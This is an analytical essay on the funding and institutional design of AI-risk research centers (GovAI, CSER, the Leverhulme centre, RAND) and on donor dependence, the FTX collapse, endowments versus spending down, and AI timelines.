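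GovAI's leaders had already thought about starting a nonprofit, partly to cut their administrative work. Most of the group's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so they had less to lose by leaving than FHI's senior staff did. GovAI did not mention the hiring freeze in its announcement, but it had good reason to be polite to Oxford because it still needed the university's approval for several FHI researchers to take part.

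Before GovAI became a separate legal entity, the Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a project's grants and runs its administration. When it relaunched, GovAI described this sponsorship as temporary. At the time, it had a core team of nine besides Dafoe and still shared a building with FHI.

GovAI's sponsorship lasted until 2024, by which time the sponsor had been renamed Effective Ventures. GovAI then set up a US charity with a British subsidiary. RAND had left Douglas Aircraft and become its own corporation in under a year, but it brought 200 professionals and an Air Force contract with it. Having a sponsor let GovAI leave Oxford before it had built its own administration.

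GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, the year it left Oxford. Open Philanthropy lists only one grant to GovAI from its Oxford years, $450,000 in 2020. That comparison exaggerates the gain, because FHI probably paid for much of the team from its own funds before the move. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe, wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programs.

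The table combines figures from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The fellowships are three-month visits for people new to the field.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year end | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |

Six more people were due to join in January 2026. (Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81.) GovAI now has about as many staff as FHI had at its peak, and it reached that size after the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring.

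Oxford's name seems to have mattered less for recruitment than FHI's staff feared. Applications to GovAI, which had left the university, rose 27-fold in two years. Interest in AI policy also grew enormously in that period, so the rise does not show that leaving helped. But GovAI probably did not need Oxford's name to attract applicants by 2025, when it accepted fewer than one in 200.

### What independence costs

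GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. About 60 percent went to staff in both years. Spending on rent and equipment rose from roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million, partly because GovAI moved from Oxford to a larger office in London and had to fit it out.

It also had to replace the administrators that a university or sponsor would have supplied. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024, when it took over the work Effective Ventures had done. It has since hired recruitment specialists, an office manager and a general counsel, while its research team grew from 11 to 17. Any organization that handles 18,000 applications would have needed some of these staff, but a small institute could not afford them.

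Independence also freed GovAI from Oxford's refusal to let Dafoe direct a center while working for DeepMind, and the new nonprofit planned to keep him as co-leader. A commenter on the forum asked how an organization led in part by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, government or academia. At the time, it also did not accept money from private companies.

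Dafoe eventually became GovAI's president, an advisory role, and sat on its advisory board. When GovAI became its own legal entity in 2024, it turned the advisory board into a board of directors. Dafoe left the board then, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. The five directors now include Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both saw FHI's relations with Oxford from the inside. The board can replace GovAI's director, and no university faculty can stop it from hiring a successor.

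GovAI has no large endowment, so it must keep raising money. At a 4 percent payout rate, it would need an endowment of almost $300 million to cover its 2025 budget. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling $13.0 million. About three-quarters of that was general support, or core funding.

The 2024 grants total $3.5 million, or 58 percent of GovAI's spending that year. The two from February 2025 total $3.4 million, or 29 percent of that year's spending. These percentages are rough, because a grant may cover more than one year and the funder may have given more later in 2025. GovAI's other named supporters in 2025 were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and people who gave through two donation websites.

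### A director's post at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) stayed inside its university. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it at Cambridge with a donation from Tallinn. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, the founders wanted to direct a small part of the university's resources and reputation to the risks of new technology.

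Like FHI, CSER relied on temporary grants. For example, the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a three-year research program directed by Rees, from December 2019 to November 2022 (Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*). When such a grant ends, the university has no money to pay the people who worked on it unless someone has won another.

A $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute was meant to give CSER steadier leadership. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) says the funding let CSER pay for its next director for a full five years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited someone of this caliber. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023.

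He stayed for about a year and a half. Columbia offered him a job as vice dean for AI initiatives, and CSER advertised for a successor to start in January 2025 for one year, full-time or part-time. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the one-year term would give the centre time to make the case for a permanent position, which would depend on the success of a new master's degree. The new director's duties included securing "longevity for the Centre within the University".

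It is unclear what happened to the remaining three and a half years of the five-year salary funding. The Future of Life Institute may have tied it to Connelly, or CSER may have spent part of it on other things. Any institute can lose its director to a better offer, but CSER could promise the next director only twelve months in the job.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war and security, became director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as director in 2026, so she has probably held the post for more than a year.

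### What does an endowed chair secure?

CSER's next large gift was a permanent endowment for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk. It came from Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software and had come to CSER through his friendship with Rees. He worked out the terms with Rees and Connelly. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls the gift a "multi-million-dollar endowment", but Cambridge has not published the exact sum.

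An earlier chair gives an idea of the cost. The Avery-Tsui Foundation offered Cambridge $6 million for a Stephen Hawking professorship of cosmology, according to Varsity's *Controversial Stephen Hawking professorship confirmed*. The core endowment was only $2 million. The other $4 million was for a salary supplement of up to £67,000, which critics thought unfair to other professors. Although the gift covered the cost of the chair, the university's governing body still had to approve it, and did so by 746 votes to 606.

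At a 4 percent payout rate, a $2 million endowment yields $80,000 a year. If a professor costs £130,000 a year today, including pension and taxes, endowing the post would take £3.25 million, or about $4.2 million. At the same rate, the Future of Life Institute's $1 million would yield $40,000 a year, too little to pay a director. Spending the $1 million over five years would provide $200,000 a year, which would be enough.

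An endowed chair secures one salary and, through its title, one subject. The university cannot drop the post to save money in a bad year. If the holder leaves, as Connelly did, the money remains and the university can appoint someone else. A center with a permanent professor also has a senior academic to argue for it on university committees.

The chair does not pay for the rest of the center. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated list by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes one assistant professor, and most of the others are research associates or have management posts. Research associates at British universities usually have fixed-term contracts that depend on grants, so a run of failed grant applications could leave the Rees Feinberg professor with very few colleagues. Even with the chair, Cambridge could close CSER and move the professor to a department.

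Amadae described the gift as "a springboard" and hoped it would attract others of the same size. Rees called it a step toward making CSER a permanent part of the university. Both were quoted in an article about the gift, and neither claimed that it had already secured the center's future.

### Teaching as a way to stay

CSER's new master's degree may do more than the chair to keep the centre open. The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience took applications for a first intake in October 2025. It covers catastrophic and existential risks and how to manage them. CSER also hosts doctoral students, who present their work at its seminars and conferences.

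The degree's fees probably help only a little. To use invented figures, if 20 students each paid £20,000, the university would receive £400,000 a year and would have to pay for teaching and its own overheads from that. The degree helps more by giving Cambridge a reason to employ people permanently. A university needs staff to teach its courses, and it understands what lecturers do, whereas Oxford's philosophers never quite understood what FHI did. Bostrom had promised his researchers that they would not have to teach, which attracted them but also meant that Oxford could easily do without FHI.

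Teaching takes time away from research, and students may not want the course in ten years. The degree is also a risk for CSER, which made a permanent director's post conditional on the degree's success. A failed course would count against a center that might otherwise have continued without drawing attention.

CSER is also now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two other Cambridge centers, one on the ethics and impact of AI and one on making AI that benefits people. The institute runs postgraduate degrees, so teaching and administration need not fall on one small center. A quarrel over what counts as good work should also be less likely, because the institute's purpose is to study technology, while FHI's parent was a department with its own subject to protect. But Cambridge controls the institute, as University College London controlled the one it decided to close,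 and three centers in one institute are easier to merge.

### Ten years of Leverhulme money

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, is in the same institute as CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million for the center in December 2015, to be spent over ten years. The center opened in October 2016, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

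FHI's 2018 grant would have paid up to £4.4 million a year for three years. The Leverhulme Trust gave £1 million a year for ten. That would not pay for 40 people, but a center can use it to offer someone a five-year post and still have half the money left when the post ends. If FHI's grant had been spread out like this, the Oxford faculty's slowness would also have done less harm, because FHI would not have needed to recruit dozens of people in a hurry.

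A center with a long grant still has to find new funding when the grant ends. If the ten years started when the center opened, they end in October 2026. An endowment paying out £1 million a year at a 4 percent rate would need £25 million, two and a half times the original gift. Cambridge does not seem to have announced a single grant to replace the original.

The center was still open under the same name in the summer of 2026. Some of its members attended an EU scientific panel in July. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced new AI projects in June and July, though it is not clear which of its centers will run them. The center also includes Ó hÉigeartaigh's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which works on the governance of the most advanced AI systems. Like most academic centers, the center will probably rely on a mixture of project grants, fees and university posts.

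If so, the long grant gave the center ten years to find other income. Sandberg had wanted this kind of funding for FHI. Whether the center used the time well will only become clear in the next few years, since until now it has had the Leverhulme money to rely on.

### AI-risk research inside RAND

An AI-risk group can also join an institute that already has trustees, administrators and a payroll. RAND became such a host after Jason Matheny took over as president in 2022. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy. Under him, RAND expanded its research on AI and biosecurity, and philanthropists paid for much of it.

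Unlike FHI, RAND hires under its own rules, can do classified work, and already has readers in government. Its clients with a direct interest in AI include the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the State Department's envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. RAND lists each as having commissioned at least $100,000 of active projects in the 2025 financial year. Those projects may not all be about AI, let alone catastrophic risk, but the contacts are useful to researchers who want governments to act.

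The access brought criticism. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Politico also linked Matheny and a colleague to effective altruism, the movement that Open Philanthropy grew out of. Critics suspected that a donor worried about extinction had bought influence over policy, and that rules shaped by that worry would distract from AI's existing harms or favor the largest companies.

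RAND confirmed that its people had advised on the order and defended this as normal work for a think tank. It says generally that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays. The defense is reasonable but limited. Governments have asked RAND for advice since 1946, and Matheny knew the subject well. He also held these views before the grants, so Open Philanthropy did not need to change his mind.

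But that does not fully answer the criticism, because a donor can influence an institute by choosing which questions to fund, even without changing any conclusions. The Air Force could do this too, but it was a public body paying for advice to itself, while Open Philanthropy was a private funder paying for advice to the government, and the public had no say in which questions it chose. RAND publishes a list of its funders, which helps readers judge this influence for themselves.

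The $15 million in grants is less than 3 percent of RAND's revenue in the year to September 2025, so RAND would easily survive losing it. The AI-risk researchers might lose their jobs, though, because an institute that has to lay people off, as RAND did in 2025, is likely to start with programs whose funding has run out. Matheny's interest also protects the work, but the trustees could appoint a president who does not share it. Joining RAND protects a program from faculty hiring freezes, but the program still needs its own funders or a host willing to pay for it.

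### How much of the field depends on one donor?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Estimates usually put its share of philanthropic spending on AI risk above half. These estimates are plausible but rough, because people disagree about which grants count. They also exclude spending by AI companies and governments.

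The figures for single centers are firmer. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $170,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 80 percent of that total. It also supplied nearly 99 percent of the combined funding that FHI received from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

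Some centers that look unrelated share the same backers. Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, also gave $5,423,018 to another Oxford center, the AI Governance Initiative, which has a different host, the Oxford Martin School. Tallinn paid to set up CSER and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for CSER's director. He also gave to GovAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was a trustee of FHI's outside charity.

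Because they share a donor, their risks are less independent than their legal forms suggest. GovAI has its own board, Oxford's initiative has a university and RAND has hundreds of clients, but a change of mind at Coefficient Giving would affect all three in the same year, GovAI most of all. For example, a hypothetical institute spends $12 million a year and has $3 million in reserve. If a donor who provides half its income stops giving, it loses $6 million a year and the reserve lasts six months. If it has four equal donors and one stops, it loses $3 million a year and the reserve lasts 12 months.

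Depending on a few donors also has advantages, because these donors understand the subject, give core funding and decide quickly. Other philanthropists have rarely wanted to pay for research on human extinction, so a center that insisted on ten equal donors in 2010 might never have opened. FHI spent its early years adapting its work to suit the outside donors who would fund it.

A supporter's reputation can be a burden to an institute. Ough notes that Elon Musk gave the first major funding for AI safety and praised Bostrom's book, but that his enthusiasm later put FHI's reputation at risk.

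### The collapse of FTX's fund

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a charity called the Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI risk. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would be unable to honor many grants it had promised, and FTX went bankrupt the next day.

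Some people had taken jobs or leases on the strength of those promises. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose money had not arrived, but it also became more selective because it had to cover more of the field's costs. Those who had relied on the newer donor turned to Open Philanthropy, and the field became more dependent on it than a year earlier.

Grantees that had already received FTX's money might have to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt, its managers can try to recover payments it made shortly beforehand, especially if the money came from fraud, so a careful institute could not spend such a grant. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco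 had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court to make it hand over information about the payments.

The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, GovAI's fiscal sponsor. In 2023 it agreed to pay FTX's managers about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX's businesses and charity in 2022. By then Britain's Charity Commission had opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures' British arm. Effective Ventures hosted many separate projects, and trouble over one donor's gifts took up the attention of the trustees and administrators they all relied on. At the end of 2023 it announced that its projects would leave to become independent or find other hosts.

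GovAI completed its move to independence in 2024 without disrupting its programs. It had first left a university that could stop it from hiring, and then a sponsor with legal troubles that GovAI had not caused. Its first audit covered its 2024 accounts. It now has to manage on its own the risk of accepting a large gift from a donor whose business may fail.

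## Should an AI-risk center be built to last?

GovAI now has its own board and no host that can close it, so it could outlast everyone who works there. That would not necessarily be good, because a center that lasts fifty years uses money that could have gone to newer groups, and the problem it studies may be settled long before then.

### Sandberg's doubts about permanence

Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for 18 years, thought it closed too early but was somewhat consoled that it had not outlived its usefulness. In FHI's final report, he warned that organizations can lose their mission and become "self-perpetuating users of resources". His personal post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) describes how this happens. Motivated people start something, and then imitators and opportunists gradually push them out, or the founders themselves become gatekeepers and administrators. A friend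 suggested to him that perhaps every organization should close after 20 years and restart if it is still useful.

Starting again is hard if an institute depends on things that take years to build. A 20-year limit would have closed RAND in 1966, eight years before its health insurance experiment began, and it would have lost its security clearances and its standing with the Air Force. The same limit would have closed FHI in 2025, only a year after Oxford did, but the staff would have known the date in advance and could have planned for it.

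Sandberg also noted that FHI had seeded many new organizations and fields. It usually took up a neglected topic, showed that research on it could make progress, attracted good people and then let the topic go. For example, Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI started in 2006, led to the forum LessWrong. Other Oxford groups took over FHI's research on insurance and on which jobs computers could automate. Carrick Flynn, the former administrator who counted the 308 emails, commented on the report that dozens of organizations now continue FHI's work and that its mission is safe.

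FHI's successors show that a center's ideas can survive its closure, but they are weak evidence for closing one, because they grew out of FHI while it was open. If FHI had closed in 2012, GovAI would not have started there. Flynn also remembered a time when FHI was mostly alone in its field and its work could have ended if it had closed. Closing a center is much riskier when nobody else studies its subject.

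Sandberg also worried that FHI's members may have come to share a view of the world that needed more challenge. He hoped for several centers that think differently, partly so that the field would survive the loss of any one. A time limit would help with the problem of a shared view only if new people started the next center. If the old staff reopened it with the same donor, they would probably bring that view with them.

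### Foundations that chose to run out of money

Some philanthropists have set an end date for their own foundations. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He thought that permanent funds became bureaucratic and that later generations could pay for their own needs. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, wanted to give his money away while he was alive to see the results. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. Feeney gave away $8 billion, according to *In Defense of the Forever Foundation*. The article argues for permanent foundations but acknowledges that spending down is in fashion.

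The trend toward spending down is hard to measure. *Chapter 195* (2025), a blog post, estimates that 13 percent of all foundations, and nearly half of new ones, plan to spend all their money, but these figures are rough at best. The post also mentions that the Houston Endowment dropped its plan to spend down and chose to operate indefinitely, so an end date holds only if the trustees remain committed to it.

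Of the reasons for an institution to spend its money and close, urgency applies best to AI risk. The Aaron Diamond Foundation put much of its money into AIDS research in the years when the epidemic was killing the most Americans. It then closed, but the laboratory it had founded in New York continued. Little is lost when a foundation closes, because it consists mostly of money, but closing a research center breaks up what is mostly a group of people who know how to work together.

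A few research groups also plan to end. A focused research organization is a nonprofit team that gets funding for about five years to build one scientific tool or dataset. Such tools often need a larger team than a professor can hire but would never make enough money for a company. Once the tool exists, the team has finished its job. This arrangement suits AI-risk work with a clear product, such as a test for dangerous abilities in a model. It is a poor fit for work like FHI's, where Nick Bostrom discovered how large the AI problem was only after starting a book on a broader subject.

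### What a center loses by closing

New questions can take a long time to become respectable. FHI held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer, and published a roadmap the next year. Many of the same people met in Oxford in 2023, and according to Sandberg, much of what had been speculation was by then practical. A three-year grant would have ended long before anyone could tell whether the idea was worth pursuing.

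Closing a center also scatters knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg described FHI's staff as its "local memory", the people who told newcomers which ideas others had already tried. Short contracts erode this memory even in a center that stays open. Sandberg thought they kept opportunists out but admitted they were bad for careers. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Sandberg's report, wrote that short contracts also keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who will not give up a permanent job for a temporary one.

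These are reasons to give a center long-term funding, but not necessarily to make it permanent. Sandberg preferred long, loosely restricted funding to larger sums, but he also worried about organizations that never end. Ten or fifteen years of secure funding would address both points.

### Five years or forever

Suppose a donor has £20 million for a new center, and each post costs £80,000 a year in constant prices. The money would pay for 50 posts if spent evenly over five years. An endowment of the same size with a 4 percent payout rate would provide £800,000 a year, enough for 10 posts indefinitely if the investments return 4 percent after inflation.

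The table counts researcher-years (one person working for one year) completed before advanced AI arrives, on the assumption that research on preventing a catastrophe is worth little afterward. It excludes investment returns on money the center has not yet spent.

| Advanced AI arrives after | Spent over five years | Endowed at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 150 | 30 |
| 10 years | 250 | 100 |
| 24 years | 250 | 240 |
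| 50 years | 250 | 500 |

An endowment that pays out 4 percent of the original gift each year takes 25 years to pay out the full amount, however large the gift is.

The endowed center still has its £20 million when AI arrives, and it could spend the capital before then if it foresaw the date. If it employed 10 people for seven years and then spent all its capital over the next three, it would complete 320 researcher-years by year ten, against 250 for the center that spent its money first. But it would need three years' warning and would have to grow from 10 people to more than 80 almost at once. GovAI took two years to grow from about 20 to 40.

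The researcher-years also differ in value. Fifty people who start on the same day will duplicate some of each other's work, and some research has to wait for earlier results. But early results help everyone who comes later, including people the donor never pays.

### Trammell's argument for waiting

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that many donors should spend even less at first than an endowment does. He set out the problem in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). The Global Priorities Institute lists his *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World* as a 2022 technical report.

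*Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the idea that donors may do more good by investing their money and giving it later. Trammell's first argument is that American shares have returned over 7 percent a year for a century, and money growing at 7 percent roughly doubles every decade, so it grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. He also argues that later donors will know more, since nobody two centuries ago could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. Finally, because the future may be long, he thinks the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good.

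Trammell's central claim is that most people are impatient, in that they prefer benefits sooner simply because they are sooner, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. He illustrated this with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent of the price of owning the land outright, so ownership after the first century costs only about 10 percent. Someone who cares equally about all periods can therefore buy influence over the distant future cheaply.

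Trammell's working paper *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* finds that, in the simplest cases, patient funders of a cause spend nothing early and impatient funders spend nothing later. A patient donor to AI-risk research might therefore let impatient donors pay for the centers now and save money to support them when those donors stop.

If the £20 million earned 4 percent a year after inflation and none of it was spent for 25 years, it would grow to about £53 million, enough for some 670 researcher-years at today's cost. Researchers' pay may rise faster than prices, and if the gap were 1.5 percent a year, the money would fund about 460 researcher-years, still far more than the 250 that £20 million would fund now.

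Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported on a new fund based on Trammell's idea. It started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and aimed to raise $100 million. Trammell said it would do the most good when need rose sharply or other funding fell. When FTX collapsed about a year later, $1 million was too little to rescue many of the grantees of FTX's charity, though $100 million could have been enough.

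### Replies to Trammell

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that good opportunities become more expensive over time. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million lives in poor countries today. Invested at 7 percent for a century, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if those countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only about 1.2 million people.

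Trammell replied under the post that his argument does not depend on waiting exactly 100 years. It implies only that giving at some later time would probably do more good than giving now. This is a fair answer about poverty, but it helps less with AI risk, where that later time has to come before advanced AI does.

If the donors who gave FHI about £4 million up to 2016 had instead invested all of it in 2005 at 7 percent, they would have about £17 million today. That is less than two years of GovAI's 2025 budget. Giving early looks much better in this case, because the money helped start a field that almost nobody else was funding. But FHI is a success chosen with hindsight, and other donors in 2005 surely backed unusual institutes that achieved little.

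A fund that waits can also lose its money or its purpose. Trammell recalled that Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs came to own more than a tenth of some economies, including Egypt's, before many lost their property to governments or war. Trustees may drift from the founder's goals, or keep to goals that later generations find wrong. The Rhodes Scholarships, for example, originally excluded women. Bouchard, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, adds that most Western democracies do not let a foundation save indefinitely without giving.

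Trammell made an exception for AI. He agreed that if AI will transform society soon, donors have a brief and important opportunity to spend. He applied this mostly to people who expect the change within a decade, and thought the answer was unclear over longer periods. AI might make everyone so rich that saved money is useless, or it might make saved money more productive and old institutions more stable.

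Trammell also argued that a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction that nobody can reduce hardly changes the decision about when to spend, since it acts like one percentage point off the interest rate, but that a risk research can reduce is a reason to spend now. Donors to AI-risk centers presumably believe that AI risk is reducible, so even Trammell's reasoning gives them less cause to wait. *Patient altruism*, a page that collects forum posts on the subject, includes a 2022 post by Tristan Cook that argues for spending more now on making advanced AI safe.

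### How soon will advanced AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, is among those who expect it soonest. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This trend doesn't give an arrival date, but if it continued, AI systems that could do a day's work now would be followed by ones that could do a month's work in a little over a year and a half, and a year's work in about three years.

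The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports AI timelines at the slow end of the range. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every job that is mainly not physical. An AI system could be dangerous well before it meets that demanding standard, so a center that planned around 2050 might finish its work too late.

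A center that opened at the start of 2027 would get almost the same amount of research done by the end of 2050, 24 years later, under the five-year plan as with the endowment. If the date were only three years away, the center would get five times as much done under the five-year plan.

A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or 50 years should expect 200 researcher-years from spending and 265 from the endowment. The endowment is better if research is equally valuable in both cases. But if AI arrives in 3 years, few people will have had time to prepare, so each year of research may matter more. Spending is better if a researcher-year in the 3-year case is worth a little over twice as much as one in the 50-year case. This seems likely, because in 50 years many other people would probably be paying for the same research.

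### A fixed term with a successor

A middle course is to give a center enough money for ten years and make closure the default. With £20 million, it could employ 25 people throughout. Outside reviewers would report in the seventh year, and the trustees would then decide whether to renew. Without renewal, the staff would have three years to finish their projects and find other jobs.

The reviewers would struggle to judge the quality of the work. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on the donors in this field, notes that some of the risks the donors worry about lie in the future, which limits what they can learn about whether their strategies work. If no catastrophe has happened after seven years, the center may have helped or may have made no difference. Reviewers can more easily check whether other groups now study the same questions, whether the center still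 takes up new ones, and whether anyone would found it today.

Closing well also means deciding in advance who gets the staff, money and papers. The Global Priorities Institute left its research agendas online for a "community of interested researchers", but it named no organization to take over. Its former affiliates have continued separately. Trammell, for instance, now works at the research organization Epoch AI and at Stanford, according to Forethought's *Philip Trammell*. Sandberg moved much of his work to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he hopes the Mimir Centre can become something like FHI for northern Europe. A center with its own trustees could have transferred a whole team and its remaining grants to a successor.

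An end date also has drawbacks. The best researchers may leave as soon as they find more secure jobs, so the center would need to offer them contracts that a successor promises to honor. The date may also fall at a bad time. The Leverhulme centre at Cambridge received ten years of funding, and its subject is far more urgent now than when it opened. Trustees therefore need the power to extend a center's life and donors willing to fund the extension.
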